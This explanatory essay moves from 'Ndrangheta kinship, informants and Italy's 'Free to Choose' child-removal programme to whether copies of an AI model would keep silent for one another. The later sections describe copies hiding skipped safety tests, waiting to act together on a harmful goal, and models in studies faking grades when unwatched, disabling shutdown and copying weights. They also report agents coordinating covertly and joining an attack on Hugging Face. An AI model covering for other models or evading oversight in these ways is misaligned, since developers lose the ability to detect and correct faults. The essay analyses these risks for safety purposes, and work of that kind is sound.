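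Unlike the protection programme, Di Bella's Liberi di scegliere ("Free to Choose") starts with a child rather than an informant. From 2012 his court moved children from the most dangerous 'Ndrangheta families to other parts of Italy until they turned 18, with teachers, social workers and psychologists to support them.

The legal basis is the civil code, which lets a judge restrict or remove a parent's authority when the parent's conduct seriously harms the child. The Servizio Studi del Senato's *Misure per la protezione e l'assistenza dei minorenni* (2026), a research note for senators, explains that the judiciary's governing council applied this to clans in 2017, describing parents who raise children in mafia crime as "maltreating families" because they neglect their duty to educate and protect them. Ministries, courts and charities signed an agreement that year to run the programme and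 have since renewed it several times.

Rijtano (2026) reports in *Breaking the Bloodline* that, by Judge Di Bella's count, courts across Italy have removed more than 200 children from mafia families, and about 80 per cent of those who are now adults have rejected organised crime. Di Bella also counts 34 women who left mafia households and three high-ranking bosses who became informants. Rijtano doesn't name the bosses or give dates, so outsiders can't check how important they were or whether the programme persuaded them.

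The 80 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Many clan children would never have joined a mafia anyway, and a boy whose mother chose to leave with him probably had better prospects than one whose mother stayed. If 60 per cent would have stayed out without help, the programme changed the outcome for 20 in every 100. It may also be too early to know the outcome for those who only recently turned 18.

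The Irish Examiner reports that politicians, commentators and parts of the church accused Di Bella of tearing families apart, and that a jailed boss sent him a veiled threat by remarking that everyone has children. Critics quoted by Rijtano argue that taking away parental rights because of a family's criminal associations sets a bad precedent for state interference. Supporters reply that children raised in mafia families are not free to choose a life without crime, that courts assess each case separately, and that a parent can regain authority.

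The critics' concern is greater when a parent is also a potential informant. If a court returned a child in exchange for evidence, the state would be using the child as a hostage, as Cacciola's parents did. The law parliament passed in July 2026 reduces this danger because families can get help without giving evidence. But a father under arrest may still believe that talking will improve his chances of seeing his son.

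The official text, *Misure per la protezione e l'assistenza dei minorenni* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), covers three groups of minors: children of people under investigation, on trial or convicted for mafia crimes, if a court has already intervened to protect them; minors who face such charges themselves and want to leave; and victims of mafia violence or intimidation. Young people already in the programme can stay until they are 25. A parent who wants to leave the mafia with the child can also get help. The juvenile court can order an immediate move, a new name or cover documents, and provide housing and an allowance for up to two years, with a possible third year.

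Police and judges must also tell juvenile prosecutors when a parent of minors faces arrest for mafia crimes, so the prosecutors can check on the children. The law came into force on 9 August, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *‘Free to Choose’*. It gave ministers 90 days to issue decrees setting out how the measures will work.

Before this change, a woman who fled without testifying could not legally change her name. Senator Enza Rando, who has sheltered such women, told Rijtano that the mafia could trace them through their work contracts. A mother can now leave without accusing anyone, so in the formula's invented example, the 10 for her father and brother no longer counts against leaving. The 15 for getting her children out outweighs the remaining 6 for danger and exile, so she leaves, although prosecutors learn nothing from her.

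Doing this for many families will be expensive. Chiara Colosimo, president of the parliamentary anti-mafia commission, expects about 400 children to enter each year, twice as many as Di Bella has counted since 2012. The law's estimated cost for 2027 is about 11 million euros, or 27,600 euros for each of 400 children, and this has to cover any mothers who move with them. If each child stays for two years, the programme will have about 800 children in 2028 and 14,800 euros for each.

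Two million euros a year will come from funds set aside under the 1991 protection decree, so the programmes for informants and for children will share some funding. Salvatore Vella, chief prosecutor in the Sicilian town of Gela, supports the law but told the Irish Examiner that without more staff and funding it could remain "largely on paper".

### Inherited enemies and shared surnames

A clan's sons also inherit its quarrels. In San Luca, in eastern Calabria, a feud between the Nirta-Strangio and Pelle-Vottari clans began in 1991. It was still going when gunmen killed six men outside an Italian restaurant in Duisburg, Germany, on 15 August 2007. One of the dead had just turned 18, so he was a small child when the feud began.

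Business partners can end a dispute by parting, but a man can't stop being someone's nephew, and his enemies may take revenge on him for something his uncle did before he was born. He may stay closer to his relatives because they are the only people likely to defend him. But a feud that will reach her sons gives a mother another reason to take them away.

Family recruitment also makes members easier to identify than they would be in an organisation of unrelated men. If police know that a man belongs to a clan, they can look for other possible members in the town's birth register. In May 2026 a court in Catanzaro set new sentences for defendants in Rinascita-Scott, a huge case against clans around Vibo Valentia, in south-western Calabria. Ten of the 29 people listed in Corriere della Calabria's *Rinascita-Scott, l’appello bis dopo gli annullamenti* (2026) shared four surnames.

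A surname can be a misleading clue, since many people in a small area share one without being close relatives, and many relatives of clan members commit no crime. Even an accusation from inside the family may not stand up in court. The collaborator Andrea Mantella accused his cousin Vincenzo of extortion, but a court acquitted Vincenzo. Il Vibonese's *Sorveglianza speciale per Vincenzo Mantella, la Cassazione annulla con rinvio* reports that the Court of Cassation then ordered judges to reconsider a three-year police supervision order against him, because they had not taken the acquittal into account. He remained a defendant in the Rinascita-Scott case, where prosecutors asked for a 12-year sentence in October 2026.

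### Rinascita-Scott

Rinascita-Scott, the largest trial ever held against the Vibo Valentia clans, including the Mancuso, followed more than 300 arrests on the night of 19 December 2019. The main trial lasted two years and ten months, and the judges acquitted about 130 of the 338 defendants, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). OCCRP's *Italy* (2023) reports that they convicted the other 207, including politicians and members of law enforcement, on 20 November 2023. The sentences ranged from ten months to 30 years and totalled more than 2,120 years, according to Gazzetta del Sud's *Rinascita, è maxi processo anche in secondo grado* (2024).

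After that verdict, the appeal judges agreed to hear evidence from four informants, Onofrio Barbieri, Pasquale Alessandro Megna, Antonio Accorinti and Francesco Fortuna, on 27 and 28 March 2025, according to messinaantiusura.it (2025).

The appeal verdict in December 2025 was much milder. L'Indipendente's *Maxiprocesso Rinascita-Scott* (2025) reports 154 convictions, 50 acquittals and ten cases that had passed the time limit for prosecution. The sentences came to 1,200 years, a little over half the earlier total. Prosecutors had asked for only six acquittals, according to Gazzetta del Sud's *Processo d’Appello di Rinascita Scott. I giudici riscrivono la maxi inchiesta* (2025), which adds that the convictions largely confirmed who led the clans.

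The judges did not accept that the clans had taken over the local economy. Italian law increases the sentence when a mafia finances its businesses with the proceeds of crime, and the judges found no proof of this, according to Gazzetta del Sud's *Rinascita Scott, cosche feroci ma non controllavano l'economia* (2025). Insiders may not have known enough to prove it. A collaborator can say who gave him orders or who attended a ceremony, but he may never have seen the accounts. The professionals who had seen them were often outsiders. The court did sentence the former senator Giancarlo Pittelli to seven years and eight months for assisting the mafia from outside. Prosecutors described him as a link between the clans, masonic lodges and state institutions.

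In a separate murder case, an appeal court in October 2025 upheld a life sentence for Domenico Bonavota, a boss from Sant'Onofrio, for ordering two killings in 2002, and reduced two other bosses' life sentences to 30 years. It also acquitted a defendant after finding that the photo identification had been influenced, according to messinaantiusura.it's *Una collana d’oro decisiva per l’assoluzione* (2026).

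Other defendants chose a fast-track trial, in which judges decide from the prosecution's file and reduce any sentence by a third. In May 2025 the Court of Cassation rejected the same economic aggravating factor in these cases, so the Catanzaro court had to set new sentences a year later, the longest of which was 20 years. A lawyers' strike has since postponed the final hearing for 28 of these defendants until 19 March 2027, according to Il Vibonese's *Rinascita Scott, lo sciopero dei penalisti fa slittare di quattro mesi* (2026). Prosecutors were still asking for sentences of up to 20 years against another 15 defendants in October 2026, Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Rinascita Scott, Appello bis per 15 imputati* (2026) reports.

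The first final convictions from the main trial came in January 2026. Corriere della Calabria's *Rinascita Scott, prime condanne definitive per i clan del Vibonese* (2026) reports that five men, including two alleged bosses, had agreed their sentences with prosecutors during the appeal. The sentences ranged from 10 years and eight months to 19 years. Such an agreement can shorten a man's sentence without requiring him to accuse a relative.

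Such options make informing less attractive. Collaborating can take 6 to 9 years off an 18-year sentence, but a fast-track trial alone would reduce it to 12 years, and doing both would reduce it to between 6 and 8. A man who was going to choose the fast track anyway would shorten his sentence by only another 4 to 6 years by collaborating, and he would have to give evidence against his own family.

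## Whether copies of an AI system would have the same reasons for trust

A clan waits at least 14 years before it baptises a boy, and he may still inform on it later, as Emanuele Mancuso did. A company can start 1,000 copies of an AI model in an afternoon. Suppose the copies write software, and some skip safety tests to finish sooner. Any copy could report this to the people in charge, who might then retrain the model or stop using it. Would anything keep the copies silent, as kinship usually does in a clan?

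### Copies and lineages

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on as many computers as they can pay for. Systems running with identical weights are copies of one another.

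Copies can still behave differently. Each works from its own instructions, documents and conversation, and most systems pick their words partly at random, so two copies may answer even the same question differently.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts. This changes the weights, so the result is a new model. Models descended from the same base model share a training lineage. If one firm fine-tunes a base model to check contracts and another fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions, the two products share a lineage but are not copies.

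Copies and close relatives may well make up most of the AI systems in use. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer can cheaply run many copies of a trained model, and most organisations will find it cheaper to license one than to train their own. A government that wants its own model will probably repeat a method that has already worked, because a failed training run wastes so much money. Developers also build new models from old ones or with their help. If an early model has a hidden fault, its copies and many of its successors may have it too, and there may be no system without the fault working alongside them to report it.

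However, AI systems can be alike in one respect and differ in others. Two firms may use the same training method on different data. A model that one firm fine-tunes to sell insurance may treat a customer's secrets differently from a model that another firm fine-tunes to audit the seller. It is an open question how far fine-tuning changes a general model's aims rather than only directing it to a particular task.

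### What copies know about each other

In an 'Ndrangheta family, a boy's uncles know him because they watched him grow up. A copy of an AI system can predict another copy by working out what it would do itself in the same position, but only if it knows what that position is. One copy may have instructions to report every skipped test, while another has instructions to finish by Friday whatever happens. They have the same weights, but the first is much more likely to inform on the other, and the second normally cannot see the first one's instructions.

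The developer may also have secretly fine-tuned some of the systems to report misconduct. An altered system can also claim to be an ordinary copy, so the claim proves nothing. The equivalent for a clan would be if the police had secretly replaced a nephew with an informant who had his face and memories. If the developer has altered 5 per cent of the systems, a group of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

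Most of the thinking about trust between copies concerns a different technology, whole brain emulation. An emulation would be software that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines firms training one emulation for a job and then copying it a million times. Emulations would have human attachments and a human fear of death, which a language model may lack, so arguments about them apply only partly to AI models.

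Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that anyone with a saved emulation could get to know its character unusually well by putting copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and by inspecting the software directly. Every later copy would start with the loyalties the tests had revealed. Experience might then change a copy's values, so Shulman suggests that copies could agree to be deleted after a short period of work and replaced by fresh copies from the same saved state.

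Hanson told Andy Fitch in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that a new emulation would be recognisably the person scanned the day before, until enough new experience had changed its personality and moods. Language models change less in this way, since their weights usually stay fixed while they run and each new conversation starts from the same point. But Hanson assumes that people could do little to an emulation beyond copying it, erasing it or changing its speed. Developers can easily fine-tune AI models, so undetected changes are a greater danger for copies of a model than for his emulations.

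Whoever runs Shulman's tests also learns from them. Members of a clan share what they know about a boy and keep it from the police. With AI models, the developer can stage the situations and compare the weight files, while the copies have to rely on what other copies tell them.

### Whether copies share gains and losses

In the earlier formula, w is how much the member cares about a relative, and that relative's loss counts against informing in proportion to w. For copies, w depends on their goals. Here, a system has a goal if it tends to choose actions that bring about a particular result, whether or not it feels anything.

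Being alike does not by itself give one copy of an AI system a reason to protect another. Suppose two copies manage investments for different clients. If each has the goal of making its own client richer, their identical weights make them rivals, and they will bid against each other for the same shares. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because they refer to whoever holds them. If both copies instead have the goal of a stable market, they may disagree about the facts, but neither gains at the other's expense.

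Copies of an AI system would not necessarily have the same reasons to trust each other as relatives do. Developers choose which models to keep, and a model can do its job well without ever helping another copy of itself. Hamilton's rule therefore may not apply to AI copies as it does to genetically identical organisms, which have the highest possible relatedness, r = 1.

Shulman thinks competition would produce such help among emulations. He describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Because workers are more productive at some times than others, a group could save an emulation at its peak, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival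 would try to escape deletion. If competition had pushed wages down to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid these emulations for computers.

He also explains why an emulation might deliberately create loyal copies. Suppose A plans to make two copies of itself, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B could give up 1 unit of benefit so that C gains 3, A would want B to do it. A selfish B would refuse, so A has a reason to make B and C care about each other before it copies itself.

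With AI models, however, the developer makes the copies. A company that uses 1,000 copies to write software would like them to help one another finish the work, but it has no reason to want them to hide skipped tests. It may train them to report one another. In Shulman's example, the creator of the copies benefits from their loyalty, as a clan's elders benefit from the loyalty of their sons, but a developer often would not.

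Whether emulations would accept deletion depends partly on what they think counts as survival. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. As he notes, this question is about a person and a later copy. It does not cover two copies of the same original, which would be like brothers.

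Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but thought the gain might be small, since even creatures with identical values can coordinate poorly. For example, two copies that both want a project to succeed can still duplicate each other's work. Shared values may also take a lot of resources to maintain. Shulman's argument works best if a mind's values are like a small file that can be kept the same everywhere with few resources. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a large mind, and expects parts that adapt to different circumstances to drift apart.

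Hanson thinks frequent deletion also has a drawback. Copies that learn different jobs may be impossible to merge, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a copy that specializes in it. A group that keeps resetting everyone to one saved state would therefore lose much of what its members learn.

Hanson's main alternative is ordinary contracts and property rights. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to stop running when it could no longer pay. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same person would require little more. He concludes that copies trained for the same occupation would coordinate somewhat better than other workers, but he sees no reason to expect much more than that on larger scales.

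This objection is weaker where no court will enforce the agreement, as between criminals. Shulman lists political action and protecting inventions against piracy among the areas where superorganisms could coordinate without legal help. If copies were hiding something from their developer, they couldn't go to court either, so shared goals would matter much more to them.

Employers may also discourage loyalty among copies. Industrial economies grew partly by weakening family clans, whose members tended to favour relatives over better-qualified strangers and were slow to move for work. Copies of one person would have even stronger reasons to favour one another, so a firm might avoid relying heavily on any one group of them. Cosa Nostra similarly limits how many relatives can belong to the same Mafia family because it fears they would form a bloc.

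Continued training could also make a copy less willing to help other copies. Suppose one copy gives up 1 unit of reward so that another gains 3. Their combined reward rises, but the helper's own reward falls. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, so it would teach the helper to stop helping unless the developer rewarded copies for their joint result. In a clan, a helper may get something in return, as when a nephew runs an errand for his uncle and eats at his uncle's table that evening.

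### Punishment and exile

When a member of the 'Ndrangheta informs on his cousin, the court can convict the cousin and give the informant a shorter sentence. A developer cannot separate copies of an AI system in this way, because they have the same weights. If one copy reports that another skipped a test, the developer learns that the first would probably have skipped it too in the same position. Retraining or withdrawing the model then affects every copy, including the one that made the report.

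How much this matters to a copy depends again on its goals. In an invented example, each of the 1,000 copies will achieve 1 unit of its goal in its remaining work, and reporting the skipped tests is worth 5 units to the copy that does it, because its instructions ask for honesty. The report also creates a 1 per cent chance that the developer withdraws them all. The informant's own expected loss is only 0.01. The other 999 copies lose 9.99 between them, which the informant counts at 9.99 × w. It therefore informs if

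5 > 0.01 + 9.99 × w

or, roughly, if w is less than 0.5. If the copies' goals are each about themselves, w is 0 and the copy informs. If they all have the same goal for the world as a whole, w is 1 and it stays silent. With only 100 copies the others lose just 0.99 in total, so the copy informs whatever the value of w. Numbers add up here as they do for a man with many cousins in the clan.

The developer could try to make informing more rewarding, as the Italian state does. It cannot offer to spare the informant from retraining, because that would mean keeping a faulty model in use. It could promise to store the old weights or to give the informant's report special attention, but a copy could not sue to enforce that promise, whereas a collaborator of justice can sue the interior ministry.

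Threats from other copies would achieve little against an informant. If the copies managed to delete it, the developer could start another from the saved file and ask it the same questions. The copies might sabotage the informant's work, but if its run ends with the task, they would have little left to damage.

A copy also loses little by leaving. Mancuso lost most of his time with his daughter because of his decision to inform. A copy has no home town, and it keeps what it learned in training wherever its weights are moved. If the developer moved it to other work after it informed, it would lose only its contact with the other copies, which would matter only if its goals gave that contact some value. Emulations would be different. Hanson told Fitch that they would fall in love and strive for status like anyone else, so an emulation that informed on its own group might lose its friends.

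### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

Copies may have another basis for trust that depends on similarity alone. Choices are correlated when they tend to match because the choosers reason alike, without communicating. Philosophers have studied this through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate with each other or defect. In the case of skipped tests, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means informing. One version has these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

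| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first player gets more by defecting whatever the second does, 5 instead of 3 if the second cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the second defects. The same is true for the second player. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

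In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes trying this game on twenty friends for a *Scientific American* column. Each friend sent him one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would win $57, and if everyone defected, each would win $19. He asked them to choose alone and expected most to cooperate.

He argued that the players were all intelligent and had the same information. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If the dilemma has one rational answer, he reasoned, all rational players will reach it, so either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each should therefore cooperate, because everyone does better that way than if everyone defects. He called players who reason like this, and rely on the others to do so, superrational.

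Fourteen of the friends defected, earning $43 each, and six cooperated, earning $15 each. One defector said he had lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. The cooperators had not all followed Hofstadter's argument either. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Intelligence and a shared culture were evidently not enough to make people choose alike.

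Copies of an AI model ought to match more often than Hofstadter's friends did. Let p be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. A copy that cooperates can expect 3 × p, because it gets 3 if the other matches it and 0 otherwise. A copy that defects can expect 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when

3p > 5 − 4p

which means that p must be more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the copies match 90 per cent of the time, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If they match 60 per cent of the time, defecting is worth more, 2.6 against 1.8.

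The philosopher David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) showed that the required match can be much lower. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves his thousand alone. By the reasoning above, it is better to leave the thousand if the chance that both prisoners make the same choice is more than (1 + r)/2, where r is the thousand divided by the million. This threshold is 50.05 per cent, which even a very poor replica of oneself could exceed.

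David Lewis's "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem" treats the dilemma as a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take or leave a visible thousand dollars. He also gets a closed box, which contains a million only if a good predictor has foreseen that he will leave the thousand. Lewis pointed out that the best way to predict a person would be to make a replica of him, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other prisoner is such a replica, though usually a rough one. Lewis credited the philosopher Robert Nozick with the case of twins, who are nearly perfect replicas of each other.

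This calculation uses evidential reasoning, which treats one's own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. Lewis rejected it in favour of causal reasoning, which counts only what a choice causes. Neither prisoner can affect whether the other takes his thousand dollars, so each always ends up $1,000 richer by taking his own. Lewis held that taking the money, or "ratting", is rational even if the prisoners are certain that they will choose alike.

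The philosopher Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had not accepted the force of his own examples. He imagined a universe in two matching halves, in which his double does exactly what he does. If he wants a bird in the other half dead, he need only throw a stone at the matching bird in his own. Leslie admitted that this "quasi-causing" is not true causation, but thought it just as good for getting things done. A follower of Lewis can reply that the double would have thrown the stone whatever Leslie did.

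A developer can predict what copies will do without settling this dispute. Training gives copies the same tendencies, so if one reasons causally, the others do too, and they all defect and get 1 each. They do not trust one another even though their choices match perfectly. Correlated choice supports cooperation only among copies that treat the correlation as a reason to cooperate.

Shared goals have a more reliable effect. If each player counts the other's payoff as fully as his own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each, one defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other does, and Lewis would agree. If a player gives the other's payoff only a partial weight w, cooperating is always better only if w is more than 2/3. At 0.5, the weight the invented clan member gave his brother, a player still does better by defecting against someone who cooperates, since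 5 is more than 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5.

Similarity can also spread doubt. Hofstadter describes a game, suggested by the mathematician Bob Wolf, that resembles the rule of silence more closely. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems the obvious choice, but a player who notices himself hesitating realises that the others are probably hesitating too, and becomes more worried. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

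If the other 19 players decide independently, refraining is worth more than $100 only if each is at least 88.6 per cent likely to refrain. With 999 others, each must be at least 99.8 per cent likely to refrain. But if the others all choose alike, a player should refrain as long as there is more than a 10 per cent chance that they will. A large group can therefore keep silent with much less confidence in its members if they all choose alike.

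### One informant among a thousand copies

Suppose each of the 1,000 copies writing software has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the skipped tests. If they choose independently, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so at least one will almost certainly report them. If they all make the same choice, the chance that they all stay silent is 99 per cent.

Real copies would fall somewhere in between. Copies with the same instructions might act alike, while copies with different instructions choose independently of each other:

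| How the 1,000 copies choose | Chance that at least one informs |
|---|---|
| All alike | 1% |
| 10 groups of 100, each group acting alike | 9.6% |
| 100 groups of 10, each group acting alike | 63.4% |
| All independently | 99.996% |

On average, 10 copies inform in every row, but correlation changes how much that number varies. When the copies all act alike, the developer usually receives no reports and occasionally receives 1,000 at once. A company that wants to hear about problems can therefore benefit a good deal from giving its copies varied instructions, even if no single copy becomes more honest.

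A developer can question one copy of an AI system many times, returning it to the same starting point before each attempt. A prosecutor who makes a clan member a clumsy offer can't start again, because the man remembers it. If a copy has a 1 per cent chance of telling the truth each time, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one true answer. Once the developer has found a question that works on one copy, it will probably work on the others, whereas a prosecutor has to persuade each clan member separately.

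This depends on where the 1 per cent comes from. It may mean that the model informs in about one run in a hundred, because of random word choices or small differences in the situation, and repeated questioning will find those runs. Or it may reflect an outsider's uncertainty about the model, meaning that one model in a hundred of this kind would inform and the other 99 never would. Asking the same model again would then tell the developer almost nothing new, and the developer would do better to ask a differently trained model to check the work.

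The danger is greatest if the copies share a harmful goal and can recognise a good moment to act on it. A single misbehaving system might act early because its developer could replace it or a rival system with other goals could act first, and acting early would warn people. Copies with the same goal have less reason to hurry, since a replacement from the same lineage may continue their work, and they could all wait and act together.

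But similarity removes only some of the ways in which people could find out. The copies may be too incompetent to hide their actions, or a plan may fail. A system that expects to be replaced by a very different one may take a risk that it knows is a bad one. An investigator may also expose the problem in a test. Among similar AI systems, the least likely warning is one system exposing another, and a developer can partly restore this check by using models from different lineages.

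### Models that share only a lineage

A fine-tuned model can predict its relatives' behaviour only where fine-tuning has not changed it. Suppose two copies would always make the same choice in the dilemma, but each is then fine-tuned separately, with a 10 per cent chance that its choice is reversed. They still match if neither reverses or if both do, so the chance of matching is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. This is above the 5/7 that evidential reasoning requires. The case for cooperating disappears if the chance of reversal exceeds about 17 per cent. At 20 per cent, for example, the chance of matching is only 68 per cent. With Lewis's payoffs, fine-tuning could change the models far more and still leave them similar enough to justify cooperating.

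Models fine-tuned from the same base model for different jobs also share fewer risks. If a contract-checking model misbehaves, its owner may retrain it without affecting a customer-service model at another firm. Both are at risk only if someone traces the fault to the base model. Their goals may also conflict, because the contracts being checked may be with the other firm's customers. However, if fine-tuning merely directs a general model to a task, any deeper goal the base model had could survive in both.

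Hanson's point about specialists suggests that firms will often prefer specialized relatives of a model to exact copies. A model that is good at contracts is more useful to a law firm than one that is fairly good at everything. If so, exact copies may be common among systems doing the same job and rarer among systems doing different jobs, much as kinship in the 'Ndrangheta works best inside a *locale*.

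Shulman proposes joint inspection in place of kinship when AI copies come from different lineages. In his example, two states that distrust each other, each run by copies from a different superorganism, agree to restrict a dangerous technology. Teams with members from both lineages would inspect each country. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code everyone could examine. They would all see the same evidence, and each could raise the alarm independently. They could send only short public messages, to prevent hidden codes. After each inspection they would be reset to an earlier saved state, so neither country would have to fear that they would leave with its secrets.

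Each side would trust the arrangement because its own members were on the team, so it would have to be sure that nobody had altered those members. The open program is meant to prevent tampering during the inspection, but it could not show whether someone had altered the members' saved states beforehand.

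## What tests and incidents show about AI systems from one lineage

If two copies of a model help each other, loyalty is only one possible reason. They may be working on the same task, so whatever helps one helps the other. Or they may act alike because they have the same weights. To test for loyalty, a researcher has to change which system the model is dealing with while keeping the task and instructions the same.

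### Recognising their own writing

Relatives know each other by sight, but language models usually interact with other models only through text. To favour its copies because they are copies, a model must be able to recognise their writing or be told who they are.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that language models can tell their own output from text by humans or other models (self-recognition) and that they favour their own output (self-preference). In the experiments, a single model could write a text, score texts and identify their author, with different instructions for each role. "Self" here means only that the same model wrote the text, not that the model has any idea of itself.

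A model can prefer its own text without recognising it. If training has rewarded a model for short sentences, it will write them and also give high marks to essays that use them, including those of a human who happens to write the same way. This preference reflects similar taste. The model would be favouring its own essay as a clan favours a nephew only if it recognised the essay and raised the mark for that reason. A researcher can distinguish similar taste from this kind of favouritism by including essays that a stranger has written in the model's style.

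A model's ability to recognise its own writing is a weak basis for trust, because anyone can imitate a style and a copy told to write like a lawyer may not be recognisable as a copy. A model grading texts also loses nothing by favouring a particular text, whereas a clan member who stays silent may spend years longer in prison.

### Games against a copy

A model's choices are more informative when helping means giving something up. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition with a repeated public goods game in which a researcher can tell a model that it is playing against itself.

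In a hypothetical version of this game, four players have 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each player ends up with 16 tokens if everyone puts in everything, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 of a token for each one he puts in, so he does best by keeping his tokens while the others contribute.

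A model might contribute more to a pot it shares with copies because it cares about them. For each token contributed, the giver loses 0.6 and the other three players gain 1.2 in total, so a player who values their gains more than half as much as his own will contribute. A selfish player will also contribute if he treats his own choice as evidence of theirs and thinks each of them is more than 75 per cent likely to match him. A higher contribution therefore doesn't show which of these reasons the model had.

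Letting the model choose last, in the final round, would help test whether it cares about copies. Having seen what the copies contributed, it could learn nothing new about their choices from its own, and it couldn't hope for a reward in a later round. If it still gave more to copies than to strangers who had contributed the same amount, concern for copies would better explain the difference.

Contributions could also fall, because a model inclined to keep its tokens may expect a copy to do the same and so trust it less than a stranger. A model may also react to the mention of a copy only because it guesses what result the researcher wants.

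### Protecting another model

The experiments closest to omertà test whether a model will cover for another one. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* defines peer-preservation as a model acting to protect another model without being given that goal. It reports this behaviour in every model tested, including GPT 5.2, two versions each of Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). The models deliberately made errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply and copied weights elsewhere.

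In some cases the model's job was to grade other models. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), it would appear to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and alter the scores when it thought they were not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model. The model learned about its relationship with the other model from documents it read during its task.

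This is good evidence that models can protect one another without being told to. It is weaker evidence about lineage, because a peer could be any other model, and the relationship came from documents, not shared weights. A test of lineage would give a model the same documents about a copy of itself, a model with the same base, and another developer's model. If it protected all three equally, shared lineage would have made no difference.

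The eight named models come from six developers, so several lineages behave this way. This may be because all of them learned from human writing, which is full of people who protect their companions, but that is a guess. Every model did it, but possibly at very different rates. The rates matter because a clan could not rely on a member who kept silent only one time in ten.

### Traits that pass between relatives

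A clan shapes a boy's character by bringing him up. Similarly, a model can pass on a trait to another model with the same base by supplying its training data, even when the data looks empty of content. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, although cats never appeared in the data.

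Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) showed it with Gemma-3-4B.

A toy model shows how a shared starting point could help a student model pick up its teacher's traits. Suppose a model has only two weights, its output is their sum, and the second weight sets the strength of its preference for cats. The base model's weights are 2 and 3. The teacher's weights are 2 and 4, so it outputs 6. A student that starts from the base outputs 5. Training it to output 6 raises both weights by a half, to 2.5 and 3.5, which moves its preference for cats halfway to the teacher's. A student from another lineage, with weights 4 and 3, outputs 7. Training it to output 6 lowers both weights by a half, to 3.5 and 2.5, which weakens its preference for cats.

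The effect may depend on the method of fine-tuning. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers. If the title is right, developers may be able to avoid the effect by fine-tuning in another way. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models.

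Subliminal learning can make models from the same lineage more alike without the developer noticing, though it does not give them a reason to trust each other. Someone who checked the training data for signs of a harmful trait would see only numbers.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. Each agent, a running copy of a model with a computer to work on, had to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

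*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them but could remove confidential details from their report. OpenAI published its own account on the same day.

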